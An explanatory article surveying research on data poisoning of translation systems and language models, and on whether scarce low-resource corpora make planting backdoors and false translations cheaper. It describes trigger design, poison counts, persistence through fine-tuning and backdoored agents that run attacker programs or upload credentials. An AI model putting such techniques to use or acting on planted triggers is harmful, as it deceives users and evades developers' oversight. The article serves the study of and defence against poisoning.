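# Cheap data poisoning through scarce low-resource language corpora

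## What is a low-resource language, and what is data poisoning?

Data poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data to change what the trained model does. Developers of translation systems and chatbots gather much of their training text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish, so an outsider may be able to add sentences to that text without access to the developers' computers. A low-resource language has little usable digital text or few language tools, however many people speak it. Some machine translation researchers suspect that when a model has little text to learn a language from, a small amount of planted text might determine what it learns.

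### Languages with little text

Papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, use the label "low-resource" loosely. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) quotes an often-repeated description from a survey by Besacier and colleagues, which says such a language may lack a stable spelling, a presence on the web, linguists who know it, or electronic resources such as dictionaries and text collections. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) also finds broader definitions, some of which consider money and history, and others whether speakers have a say in the technology others build for them.

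Translation researchers usually define the term by counting translated texts instead. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built a translation system for 1,600 languages at Meta. In *Omnilingual MT*, they sort these languages by how many translated texts are available, most of which are single sentences. A language is low-resource if it has fewer than one million, and extremely low-resource if it has fewer than 40,000, which is roughly a Bible plus one other source. They call such definitions "somewhat arbitrary", but translation quality shifts visibly at both cut-offs. Some languages with under a thousand translated sentences are still translated well, probably because they closely resemble a larger one.

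The gap between large and small languages is enormous. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025), in *HPLT 3.0*, describe a public collection of web text with some 30 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words) in almost 200 languages. English accounts for 55% of it. Finnish, a mid-sized language on the web, comes to about 0.25%, and Basque to about 0.01%. Many languages have less than Basque. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, give shares of the pages in an early 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web on which many training sets draw:

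| Language | Speakers, first and second language | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|
| English | over 1.5 billion | 41% |
| Czech | 10 million | 1.15% |
| Basque | 750,000 | 0.049% |
| Tagalog | 80 million | 0.010% |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 million | 0.003% |
| Fijian | 350,000 | 0.0001% |

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text exists in it. Tagalog has eight times as many speakers as Czech but less than a hundredth as many pages, because the web in the Philippines is largely in English. Somali has about 25 million first-language speakers, roughly as many as Dutch, yet *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) notes that Dutch corpora are far larger. The percentages are rough because they depend on language identification, which means automatically labelling the language of a text. Burkert and colleagues think their labelling software undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts.

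Some languages have very few documents. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier collection from the same European project, with 4.39 billion documents in English, 34.8 million in Finnish and 272 in Nuer, a language of South Sudan and Ethiopia. Many other languages also have little text. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) processed almost a hundred Common Crawl snapshots and ended with text in 1,868 combinations of language and script, of which only 203 had 10,000 documents or more.

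These small collections also come from very few websites. In 70% of the FineWeb2 languages, more than half of the documents came from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, is comparatively well supplied. The web corpus in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) holds 71,567 documents from 16 sources, but 59% of the documents come from the Bashkir Wikipedia, which the public can edit. Someone who can change one such site can therefore affect much of the text a model learns the language from.

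### From a web page to a training set

Suppose a school in the Basque Country publishes a page in Basque with the sentence "The famous physicist Albert Einstein said: 'God does not play dice'", and puts an English version of the page beside it. *Putting words into the system's mouth* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses the English sentence to show how an attacker can poison a translation system.

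A crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, first has to find the page. Projects differ in what they do next, but the procedure of Burchell and colleagues is typical. Their software extracts the main text and removes menus and other boilerplate. It predicts the document's language and discards the document if the probability of that prediction is below 0.5. It also removes near-duplicates, documents of fewer than 500 characters, and documents that score badly on mechanical quality checks. They kept 15 terabytes of clean text from 4.5 petabytes of crawled material. Nearly all of these rules concern a document's form, so a false sentence in good Basque on a page of ordinary length can satisfy them.

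The Basque page is now part of a monolingual corpus, a collection of text in one language without translations. Developers use such corpora for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in ordinary text. The model learns a little Basque grammar from the school's sentence and comes to associate Einstein with physics slightly more strongly.

The same sentence can also enter a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. To find pairs, Burchell and colleagues' software splits documents into sentences, makes a rough machine translation into English to match corresponding pages, and then scores the candidate pairs. It found 1.28 billion candidates across 50 languages, of which 380 million remained after filtering and deduplication. If the school's two sentences are kept, they become one example from which a translation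 system learns to translate Basque into English.

Text without a translation can also enter a translation system's training data through back-translation, in which developers machine-translate target-language text into the source language to make extra training pairs. Alastruey and colleagues used about 135 million back-translated sentences.

An instruction-tuning set is harder to reach from a web page. Instruction tuning is the further training of a language model on example requests and answers, and a crawled page is rarely in that format. A person or program has to turn the school's sentence into a request to translate it, with the English as the answer, or into a question about who made the remark about dice. Volunteers and paid workers write such examples, and developers also convert existing datasets or generate examples with another model. Developers instruction-tune models for smaller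 languages too. *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) cites work on Vietnamese in which further pretraining followed by instruction tuning improved results on ten tasks. An attacker who wants to poison this stage will usually need to get examples into the dataset itself, since publishing a page for crawlers to find may achieve nothing.

### What an attacker plants

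The clean example pairs the Basque sentence with its correct English translation, which shows how to translate the name "Albert Einstein". The poisoned example keeps the Basque sentence but changes the English to begin "The famous physicist reprobate Albert Einstein said". The attacker hopes that a translation system trained on enough such pairs will also call Einstein a reprobate in other sentences, although nothing in the Basque corresponds to the insult.

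A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular word, phrase or other feature. In this example, the trigger is the name and the planted output, which translation papers often call the "toxin", is "reprobate". The system translates sentences about anyone else as it would have without the attack.

Researchers measure the result by the attack success rate, the share of test inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted output. *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested each attack on 100 Wikipedia sentences that contained the trigger. If 30 of the 100 translations called Einstein a reprobate, the rate would be 30%. The rate excludes sentences without the trigger, so it can be high even when very few translations in daily use are bad. Researchers also need to compare it with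 the rate for an unpoisoned model. Such a model would almost never insult Einstein, but it could produce the same output as the attack if that output resembles a common mistake.

Attackers may want different things from the same technique. A hidden backdoor suits an attacker who wants the model to appear normal. If its trigger is a name that comes up in ordinary text, such as Einstein, anyone who translates an article on relativity may see the insult. The trigger can also be an odd string of characters that nobody types by accident, but then the attacker must get that string into the text being translated.

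Planting a false belief or a mistranslation requires no special trigger. If enough Basque pages described Einstein as a disgraced fraud, a chatbot trained on them might say so however a user raised the subject, even when answering a question about relativity that never mentioned him. In translation, the distinction between this and a backdoor is less clear. Wang and colleagues gave a second example in 2021, in which "Impfstoff", the German word for vaccine, is translated as "useless vaccine". This could be called a backdoor with a very common trigger or simply a mistranslation. Wang and colleagues also changed their terms, describing Einstein as the "target" of an attack in the 2021 paper and using the same case to illustrate a backdoor in the 2024 paper.

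A cruder attack aims for general damage. Someone who fills a Basque-English corpus with wrong translations makes the system worse at everything. Developers have a fair chance of noticing, because they routinely compare a system's output with reference translations, often using BLEU, a translation quality score based on how much the two overlap. But a backdoor can leave that score almost unchanged. In 2024, Wang and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of their poisoned systems were largely indistinguishable from those of clean ones. In a small language, a low score does not necessarily mean there was an attack either, because such corpora already contain so much faulty text.

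### Training and look-up

A chatbot can repeat a planted falsehood even if its training data are clean. Many chatbots search the web or a document store while answering, and use the results to write their replies. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, has legitimate uses. For example, Alastruey and colleagues use a version of it to improve translations with material retrieved during translation.

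Poisoned training data alter a model's parameters, the numerical values that training sets. Deleting the poisoned page afterwards does not change them back, so the developer has to retrain the model or repair it in some other way. A false page that a chatbot finds through search leaves the parameters unchanged. If the chatbot repeats an insult from a page that calls Einstein a reprobate, the insult should disappear once the page is gone or the search function is switched off. One page can do both kinds of harm, by turning up in a search today and in next year's training set. But a chatbot quoting a false page does not prove that anyone has poisoned its training data.

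### The claim that scarcity makes poisoning cheap

In a 2021 paper, Wang and colleagues suggested that their attack might work better on low-resource languages, because developers with so little text are likely to use all of it, including text from dubious sources. They simulated a low-resource language by training a German-to-English system on about 200,000 sentence pairs and a similar number of untranslated English sentences, and left real low-resource languages to later work. Using German lets researchers vary the amount of data while holding the language constant. But it doesn't reproduce everything else a small language lacks, because German still has dictionaries, reliable language identification and millions of literate readers.

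"Cheap" could mean several things, and evidence that poisoning is cheap in one sense does little to show that it is cheap in another. It could mean that an attack needs few documents. In the 2021 experiments, planted sentences making up only 0.02% of the training set were enough for a successful attack. In a language with a few hundred documents online, even a large fraction of the corpus would be only a few pages.

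"Cheap" could also mean that the attack takes little money, including the costs of hosting, supplying text and getting that text into a crawl. Or it could mean that the attack takes little skill. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their attack required minimal knowledge beyond a broad understanding of how developers assemble training data. But scarcity may make the attack harder, because someone who knows no Fijian will find it hard to write a convincing Fijian sentence and will have few existing ones to copy and alter. In the 2024 study, real sentences with the chosen triggers were so sparse that the researchers had a commercial language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, generate some.

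Finally, "cheap" could mean that the attack is unlikely to be discovered. Wang and colleagues argued in 2024 that crude alterations to low-resource text are likely to go unnoticed, because few people can check the sentences and little software can do it for them. Their argument is about the people who build the training set. A Basque speaker who uses the finished translator and reads about "reprobate Albert Einstein" may notice at once.

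## Why can a few false examples outweigh the true ones?

Suppose a Basque-English corpus has a million sentence pairs, ten of which mention Albert Einstein. A translation system learns to translate his name mostly from those ten. An attacker who wants the system to write "reprobate Albert Einstein" therefore has to outweigh only ten clean examples, however large the rest of the corpus is.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, measured how many poisoned examples this takes. They call it a "collision" when a training set contains both clean and poisoned examples of the same word.

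### What planted text competes with

Training consists of many small corrections. At each step, the training software compares the model's output with the output given in an example and adjusts the parameters so that the given output becomes slightly more probable. Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, describe this with a simplified model of one layer of a language model. They treat the layer as a matrix W that turns a key k, which stands for a subject, into a value v, which stands for what the model recalls about it. One training step on an example changes the matrix by

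ΔW = γ (v − Wk) kᵀ

where γ is the size of the step. The bracket is the gap between the value in the example and the value the layer currently produces, so each step closes part of that gap. For a different subject with key k′, the same step changes the layer's output by γ (v − Wk)(kᵀk′), which is close to zero if the two keys have little in common. A sentence about the price of fish therefore barely affects what the model has learned about Einstein. Two sentences that give different accounts of Einstein push the same output in different directions.

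Real models are more complex than one matrix, but experiments broadly agree with this picture. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models answer a factual question better when more of their training documents concern it, and worse when researchers remove those documents. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same link between frequency and recall within individual languages. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned chat models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) on articles with one altered detail, such as a false founding year for the chip company Nvidia. The models still learned the false details, though less strongly, when the researchers mixed in 49 or 99 times as much unrelated Wikipedia text.

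Image generators show the same weakness, which Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) call "concept sparsity" in *Nightshade*. In a collection of 600 million captioned images, only about 0.1% of the captions mentioned dogs, and most concepts were much rarer. The researchers trained a generator on a million captioned images, with an average of 2,260 clean images related to each concept they attacked. After they added 500 mislabelled images of a concept, human raters judged that the generator drew the wrong thing 82% of the time, rising to 98% with 1,000 mislabelled images.

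### Training on 197,000 sentence pairs

Xu and colleagues trained translation systems from scratch on 196,900 German-English sentence pairs from transcribed talks. They tried to make the systems translate the German words for "immigrant" as "illegal immigrant" and the German for "help refugees" as "stop refugees". They made each poisoned pair by copying a genuine sentence and its translation, then changing only the English words for the targeted expression.

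First they removed the corpus's own clean examples, so that the planted pairs were the only examples of each expression. The corpus had only 33 clean examples for "immigrant" and none for "help refugees". They then tested each system on sentences it had not seen, 5,000 for "immigrant" and 256 for "help refugees", and counted a success only when the exact planted phrase appeared.

With 16 poisoned pairs, or 0.008% of the training set, the refugee attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. The researchers report a success rate of at least 65% with 32 pairs. Most of the increase came between 2 and 16 pairs for "help refugees" and between 16 and 32 for "immigrant". Each further pair added less, although several thousand brought the rate close to 100%. The test sentences came from the same kinds of sources as the poisoned ones, which probably helped the attack. Removing the clean examples simulates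 a word that is new to the system, such as the name of a rising politician. A small corpus also lacks clean examples of many ordinary words.

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) independently found a similar result in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*. They trained a system on 160,239 German-English pairs and tried to make it translate "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". With more than 30 poisoned pairs containing the German term, the attack succeeded on all 36 test sentences. They also tried poisoned pairs that shared only the word "coffee" with the target phrase, which a search for the full phrase would miss. These had little effect until there were more than 50, and 150 gave a success rate of just over 40%. A system can therefore learn a false translation of a phrase from sentences that never contain it, though sentences containing it are much more effective.

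The choice of words matters less than one might expect. Xu and colleagues planted 32 poisoned pairs for each of five organisations and five famous people, and the attacks generally worked. The pairs added a phishing link after names such as "Stanford University" and the word "fraud" before names such as "Albert Einstein". The researchers also tried ten adjectives in front of "immigrants" and found that those rarer in the training data tended to work better, with a correlation of −0.47 between frequency and success. They suggest this is because a system learns a rare word mostly from the poisoned pairs. With only ten adjectives, though, a correlation of that size could be due to chance.

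Xu and colleagues compared three designs for translation systems and found that the one that translated best, the Transformer, was also the easiest to poison. Most current language models use this design. An older recurrent network translated worst and was the hardest to poison. The researchers' explanation is that a system that learns translations more efficiently also learns the bad ones more efficiently.

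### When clean examples are present

Clean examples make the attack harder. After Xu and colleagues put 16 clean examples of "immigrant" into the training set, an attacker needed about twice as many poisoned pairs to reach a success rate of 80%. With 1,024 clean examples of "help refugees", the success rate rose most steeply between 512 and 1,024 poisoned pairs, instead of below 16. When clean examples far outnumbered poisoned pairs, the success rate fell towards zero.

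The ratio of poisoned to clean examples doesn't reliably predict how often an attack will succeed. Xu and colleagues tested equal numbers of each, first 16, then 128, then 1,024. The attack succeeded more often as the numbers grew, and they concluded that the absolute counts mattered more than the ratio.

One likely reason is that a system needs a certain number of examples before it can produce a phrase at all. After training on 16 examples of "immigrant" and 16 of "illegal immigrant", it may translate the German word as something else entirely, in which case the attack counts as a failure even though the translation is wrong. So even if a tiny corpus has only three clean examples of a word to compete with, an attacker can't assume that four poisoned ones will be enough for the system to learn the phrase.

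In image generation, Shan and colleagues found that the number of poisoned images needed for a 90% success rate rose linearly with the number of clean images related to the concept. It averaged 2% of the number of clean images, because they had optimised each poisoned image for maximum influence. Xu and colleagues used ordinary sentences and needed far more.

The clean examples also have to be the right kind. Those in the translation experiments contradicted the poison directly because they contained the trigger word and its correct translation. Clean text without the trigger can make the poison more effective, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found with a chat model in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned the model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of it that had been told to answer everything in German. Each request came from a user called Michael, and the lists contained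 no German words. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and everyone else's in English.

Clarke and colleagues think the added lists provide contrast. If every training example mentions Michael, the data don't show whether the odd behaviour is tied to his name or to the task of listing numbers. Once other users appear with normal lists, only his name distinguishes the two kinds of example. Their experiments concern hidden traits in chat models and labels in an image classifier, so the results may not carry over to translation. But they give reason to doubt that adding clean text to a corpus always dilutes the poison in it.

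### A corpus of 30 million pairs

An attack that works on a small training set might fail on a large one, so Xu and colleagues retrained the system that had won the German-to-English task at a leading translation competition in 2019. Its training set had 29.6 million sentence pairs, including 6,356 clean examples of "immigrant" after the researchers removed those that overlapped with their attack and test sentences. The first, third and fourth columns below are their figures, and the second is the number of poisoned pairs divided by the number of clean ones.

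| Poisoned pairs | Poisoned pairs per 100 clean examples | Attack success rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 40.7 |
| 512 | 8 | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 129 | 96.4% | 40.6 |

The common word was much harder to attack than the rare one. In the smaller corpus, 32 pairs were more than enough, whereas here 512 had almost no effect. But 4,096 pairs, only about 0.014% of the training set, were enough for a success rate of 87%. An attacker who looked only at corpus size would greatly overestimate the work involved.

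Clean pairs also outnumbered the 2,048 poisoned ones three to one, yet the attack succeeded more than half the time. The planted phrase, "illegal immigrant", may have helped because it contains the correct translation, "immigrant". The clean examples therefore reinforce that word and conflict only with "illegal".

Xu and colleagues estimate that an attacker might need dozens of web pages to plant 4,096 pairs, which they consider costly. A web-mining tool would also have to pick up those pairs. The developers' usual tests would have given them little warning, since BLEU barely changed. In the smaller corpus, BLEU improved on sentences containing "immigrant" or "illegal" as the researchers added more poison, probably because the planted pairs were otherwise good translations on the same topic. A developer could take that improvement as a sign that the poisoned source was valuable.

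### No built-in preference for the truth

A model may not favour the correct version even when true and false examples are equally common. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest of the main models gave it 59%. When the errors all followed one false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the size of the model. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. A false rule of another type did lose some probability, so consistency alone doesn't determine the result.

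Poisoned examples are usually consistent, because the attacker wants the same output every time. In the matrix model of Peng and colleagues, identical falsehoods push the output in one direction and add up, while random errors push in many directions and largely cancel out. To test this, they compared articles that all contained the same false detail with articles containing scattered errors, mixing each set with 99 times as much clean text. With 200 altered samples on well-known topics, the repeated detail raised the error rate by about a third more than the scattered errors did.

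True examples can be less consistent than planted ones. Ten translators might defensibly translate one German word as "immigrant", "migrant" or "newcomer". Similarly, Shan and colleagues argue that real photographs of dogs vary so much that they partly interfere with one another during training, so the researchers chose poisoned images that closely resembled each other.

The style of false examples can matter as well as their number. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports that pretrained language models that met conflicting claims learned more readily from formal text with few spelling mistakes. It also found that models tend to favour features that, in the rest of the data, appear in text that agrees with the majority. An attacker who writes clumsy Fijian may therefore need more copies of a false claim than one who writes it well. A polished false page could also have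 an advantage over genuine text that volunteers wrote informally.

### Poison before and after fine-tuning

Developers rarely train a translation system for a small language from scratch. They often take a system that someone else has trained and fine-tune it on the text they have. Xu and colleagues tested poisoning at both stages, using the talks for initial training and 361,400 sentence pairs of news commentary for fine-tuning.

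The effect of poison from the first round almost disappeared. The researchers planted between 2 and 8,192 poisoned pairs for "immigrant" in the talks, then fine-tuned the systems on clean commentary with varying numbers of clean examples. Averaged over all the amounts of poison, the attack's success rate peaked at 3%, with eight clean examples. With four or fewer, the systems could no longer translate "immigrant", so they couldn't produce "illegal immigrant". With 16 or more, the correct translation replaced the poisoned one.

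The 3% average includes doses too small to work anyway, so the most heavily poisoned systems may have done worse. The fine-tuning set was also nearly twice as large as the original training set. Fine-tuning may remove much less when a developer has 5,000 sentence pairs in a small language and a system trained on many millions.

Correct translations from the first round were just as fragile, and protected less against the attack than correct translations in the same set as the poison. When Xu and colleagues put up to 8,192 clean examples in the first training set and the poison in the second, the attack succeeded more often than when they trained a new system on the second set with the same clean and poisoned examples together.

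They then fine-tuned the released version of the competition-winning system on the talks, with 32 poisoned pairs added, and the attack succeeded nearly 80% of the time. When the same design was trained from scratch, the attack had needed thousands of poisoned pairs to reach that rate. The thousands of correct examples in the earlier training data gave the finished system little protection against 32 false ones in a smaller, later set. Shan and colleagues saw something similar in image generators that had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean samples. When they updated these models on 100,000 new captioned images, 750 mislabelled ones were enough for an 85% success rate.

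Language models appear to retain more of what they learned earlier, whether it is true or false. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained pretrained models on passages about 52 well-established facts, some stated correctly and some falsely. When half of the passages were false, the models preferred the false answer only 27% to 33% of the time. Even when all or nearly all the passages were false, the rate peaked at about 64%. Knowledge from pretraining presumably made the correct answers more likely. But the models' answers shifted more on common everyday facts than on specialised ones, the opposite of what we would expect if only the number of clean examples mattered.

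Poison can also last longer in these models than it did in translation. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that further pretraining on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly and did not remove it. Ordinary text may seldom contain the trigger, so little of it would contradict the planted behaviour. Correcting a false fact directly works better but can be incomplete. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), truthful training restored models' answers about capital cities, but the models still performed worse in a guessing game that relied on those answers.

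### What this means for a scarce language

If these translation results hold for small languages, the fine-tuning set is the most exposed part of the process, because it is small, is used last, and may contain very few clean examples of a given word. Corpus size only roughly indicates how many there will be. "Immigrant" had 33 clean examples in 196,900 pairs of transcribed talks but 823 in 361,400 pairs of news commentary. In a corpus of 40,000 pairs, the size below which Alastruey and colleagues call a language extremely low-resource, those rates would give about 7 examples or about 90. A corpus that is mostly a translated Bible may contain no examples of the word.

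A developer who fine-tunes on the Bible and a few scraped news sites could thus leave most modern political vocabulary open to poisoning, even if the system handled those words correctly before. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests a related risk for language models trained on web text: an attacker may find it easier to fill a lower-resource language's share of the web with planted text. The paper does not test this on such a language.

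Xu and colleagues' experiments used German, with preliminary tests on French that gave similar results, so they reproduce only one feature of low-resource languages, the shortage of sentence pairs. A system fine-tuned for a real low-resource language may already have been trained on closely related languages, which could reinforce either the correct translation or the planted one. Xu and colleagues also used a German dictionary to find every form of their trigger words. The results could differ in a language where a noun takes dozens of forms, because each form may appear in only a few examples, clean or poisoned.

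Poisoned pairs were also easier to produce in German. Xu and colleagues searched more than 100 million existing German-English pairs for sentences to alter. They found about 15,000 usable pairs for "immigrant" but only 256 for "help refugees", and they kept all 256 for testing. To make poisoned pairs for that phrase, they collected English sentences and translated them into German with another competition-winning system. An attacker working in Fijian would have no comparable collection to search.

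## Does the number of poisoned documents matter, or their share?

Studies of poisoned pretraining used to assume that an attacker has to poison a certain percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. If that is right, small languages are easy targets because they have little text. An attacker would have to plant about 1,000 documents to make up 0.1% of a million, but only about ten to make up 0.1% of 10,000. If an attack instead takes a fixed number of documents regardless of the collection's size, the attacker needs as many in Basque as in English.

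In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

### 72 models and 250 documents

The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and other institutions, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens and the smallest on about 12 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned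 documents.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

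The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the increase then exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Larger models also learn more from each example, which might have made up for the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the data help to rule this out. They vary the clean text fourfold while the model stays the same size, and the attack worked about equally well in all of them.

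### Other behaviours, and poison packed together

Gibberish is easy to teach, so the researchers also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples switched language about equally often, whatever the share. German was only the planted output, so the test does not directly measure the effect of poisoning a small language's corpus.

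The arrangement of the poisoned samples made some difference. Training updates a model after each batch of examples, and each batch in this test held 1,024. The attack needed more poisoned samples in total when half of a batch was poisoned than when a tenth was. In another test, with fully poisoned batches, the attack took four batches, or about 4,000 samples, to succeed reliably, whether the model had already trained on 35,000 clean batches or 142,000.

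Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates containing poison, and packing the same poisoned documents into fewer batches provides fewer of those updates. They don't expect real attacks to concentrate poison this way. It is more likely in a small language, where a few hundred planted sentences could make up a tenth of a fine-tuning set, and each sentence would then have slightly less effect.

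How long the backdoor lasted also varied with the arrangement, but the researchers compared only three arrangements and drew no general rule. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened the backdoor, with most of the loss coming early, and fine-tuning weakened it further. When the researchers poisoned a chat model at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Examples aimed at the planted behaviour worked faster. A version of GPT-3.5 that had learned to switch to German did so much less often after 50 to 100 German questions with English answers, and in under 30% of cases after 100.

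### The fine-tuning test

For the main fine-tuning test, Souly and colleagues trained the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. A formula that fits the results is

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Under this formula, a dataset one hundredth of the size, 1,000 examples instead of 100,000, saves the attacker only three or four poisoned examples, whatever success rate he or she is aiming for. The researchers caution that other formulas would fit as well.

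The researchers repeated the German test by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. But the threshold depends on the training settings. With 1,000 examples, it rose from 20 to 90 poisoned examples when they made each training step smaller.

The makeup of the Llama test's dataset limits what the test can show about clean text. For every poisoned example, it also had one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The researchers varied only the number of harmless requests independently, so they changed the amount of unrelated text a hundredfold but never the ratio of poisoned examples to the clean examples most like them.

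### Harder targets need more poison

The figure of 250 documents became well known, but it was sometimes repeated without its conditions. In its own summary, Anthropic limited the finding to simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that a model producing gibberish is very different from one that secretly sends out data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading models.

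Later experiments support this objection. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining of three models and then trained them on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program. With 250 poisoned documents, none of the models did so. With 2,500, the highest rate in the main tests was 1.4% of requests, even though the agent had 32 attempts at each request and a single bad attempt was enough to count.

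With 50,000 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the results were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each figure comes from one run, and chance probably explains much of the spread, since three runs of the largest model with about 500,000 poisoned documents ranged from 3.8% to 20%. Hu and colleagues made the behaviour harder and also required it to survive later clean training, so their results don't show which change raised the number of poisoned documents needed. The results also don't show that the share matters, because no comparison changed the amount of clean text while keeping the model and the number of poisoned documents the same.

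Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, varied the number and share of poisoned examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs. They taught an agent to upload a user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. The success rate never reached 90% in runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples were nearly half of the data. It usually did in runs with about 1,000 or more. Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance, with success rates from 23% to 99.7% for the same mixture of data.

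Other fine-tuned backdoors need far fewer poisoned examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), ten had no effect and 25 gave a success rate of 100%, in one run each. The choice of examples matters too. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) describes a test in which two carefully selected examples had no effect, three gave a success rate of 33% and four gave 76%. The number an attacker needs may stay the same as a corpus grows, but it varies widely between behaviours and training methods.

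### Attacks in which the share does matter

Someone who wants to make a model worse at everything, instead of planting a backdoor, has to work against all of its clean training text, and here the share is decisive. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on text with a varying fraction of corrupted tokens and measured perplexity on clean text. The relative increase followed a power law,

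Δ ≈ C ε^a

where ε is the poisoned fraction, and C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. If this law also holds for a small corpus, a corpus one hundredth of the size takes one hundredth of the poison to damage equally. But Halder and colleagues didn't test a small language inside a large multilingual corpus. A model's Basque might deteriorate with the poisoned share of the Basque text, or with the share of everything the model reads.

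The one study of this kind in a smaller language also concerns general damage. In *Evaluating Language Model Vulnerability to Poisoning Attacks in Low-Resource Settings*, Plant, Giuffrida and colleagues (2024) altered examples in the data used to train language models for particular tasks. When they poisoned over half of the examples, the performance of BERT, an older model, fell by more than 30% on average. They also ran the first such evaluation in Basque and found Basque models vulnerable to the same form of attack.

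A result from Basque instead of German is useful, but it has little to do with planting a few documents. At a ratio of 50%, an attacker has to alter 500 of 1,000 examples, and a model that learns from mostly wrong examples will do badly in any language.

The effect of planted opinions may depend partly on the number of poisoned documents and partly on their share. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and increased the clean text in proportion to model size. At a given poisoned share, the pretrained models of all sizes had about the same bias, especially at the higher shares, although the largest model was trained on 20 times as much poisoned text as the smallest.

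We would expect this if ordinary text about Boeing and Airbus competes with the planted text. But the model size and the amounts of clean text and poison all grew together, so the result doesn't prove it. Instruction tuning on clean data also removed more of the bias from the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, while those with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15%.

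### What a small corpus does and doesn't change

Souly and colleagues used triggers such as a nonsense string or an invented Latin phrase, which don't turn up in ordinary documents, so the clean text contained no competing examples of them. This is probably why 20 times as much clean text made so little difference. For the same reason, removing clean text shouldn't make much difference either, and their result gives no reason to expect that an attack in a small language would need fewer poisoned documents.

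In some languages, 250 documents would be a very large share of the data. They would nearly double the number of Nuer documents in the web collection of Burchell and colleagues, but would be a negligible fraction of its billions of English documents. If the number matters rather than the share, attacks in the two languages need the same amount of poison, but the Nuer one would be much easier to spot if anyone looked.

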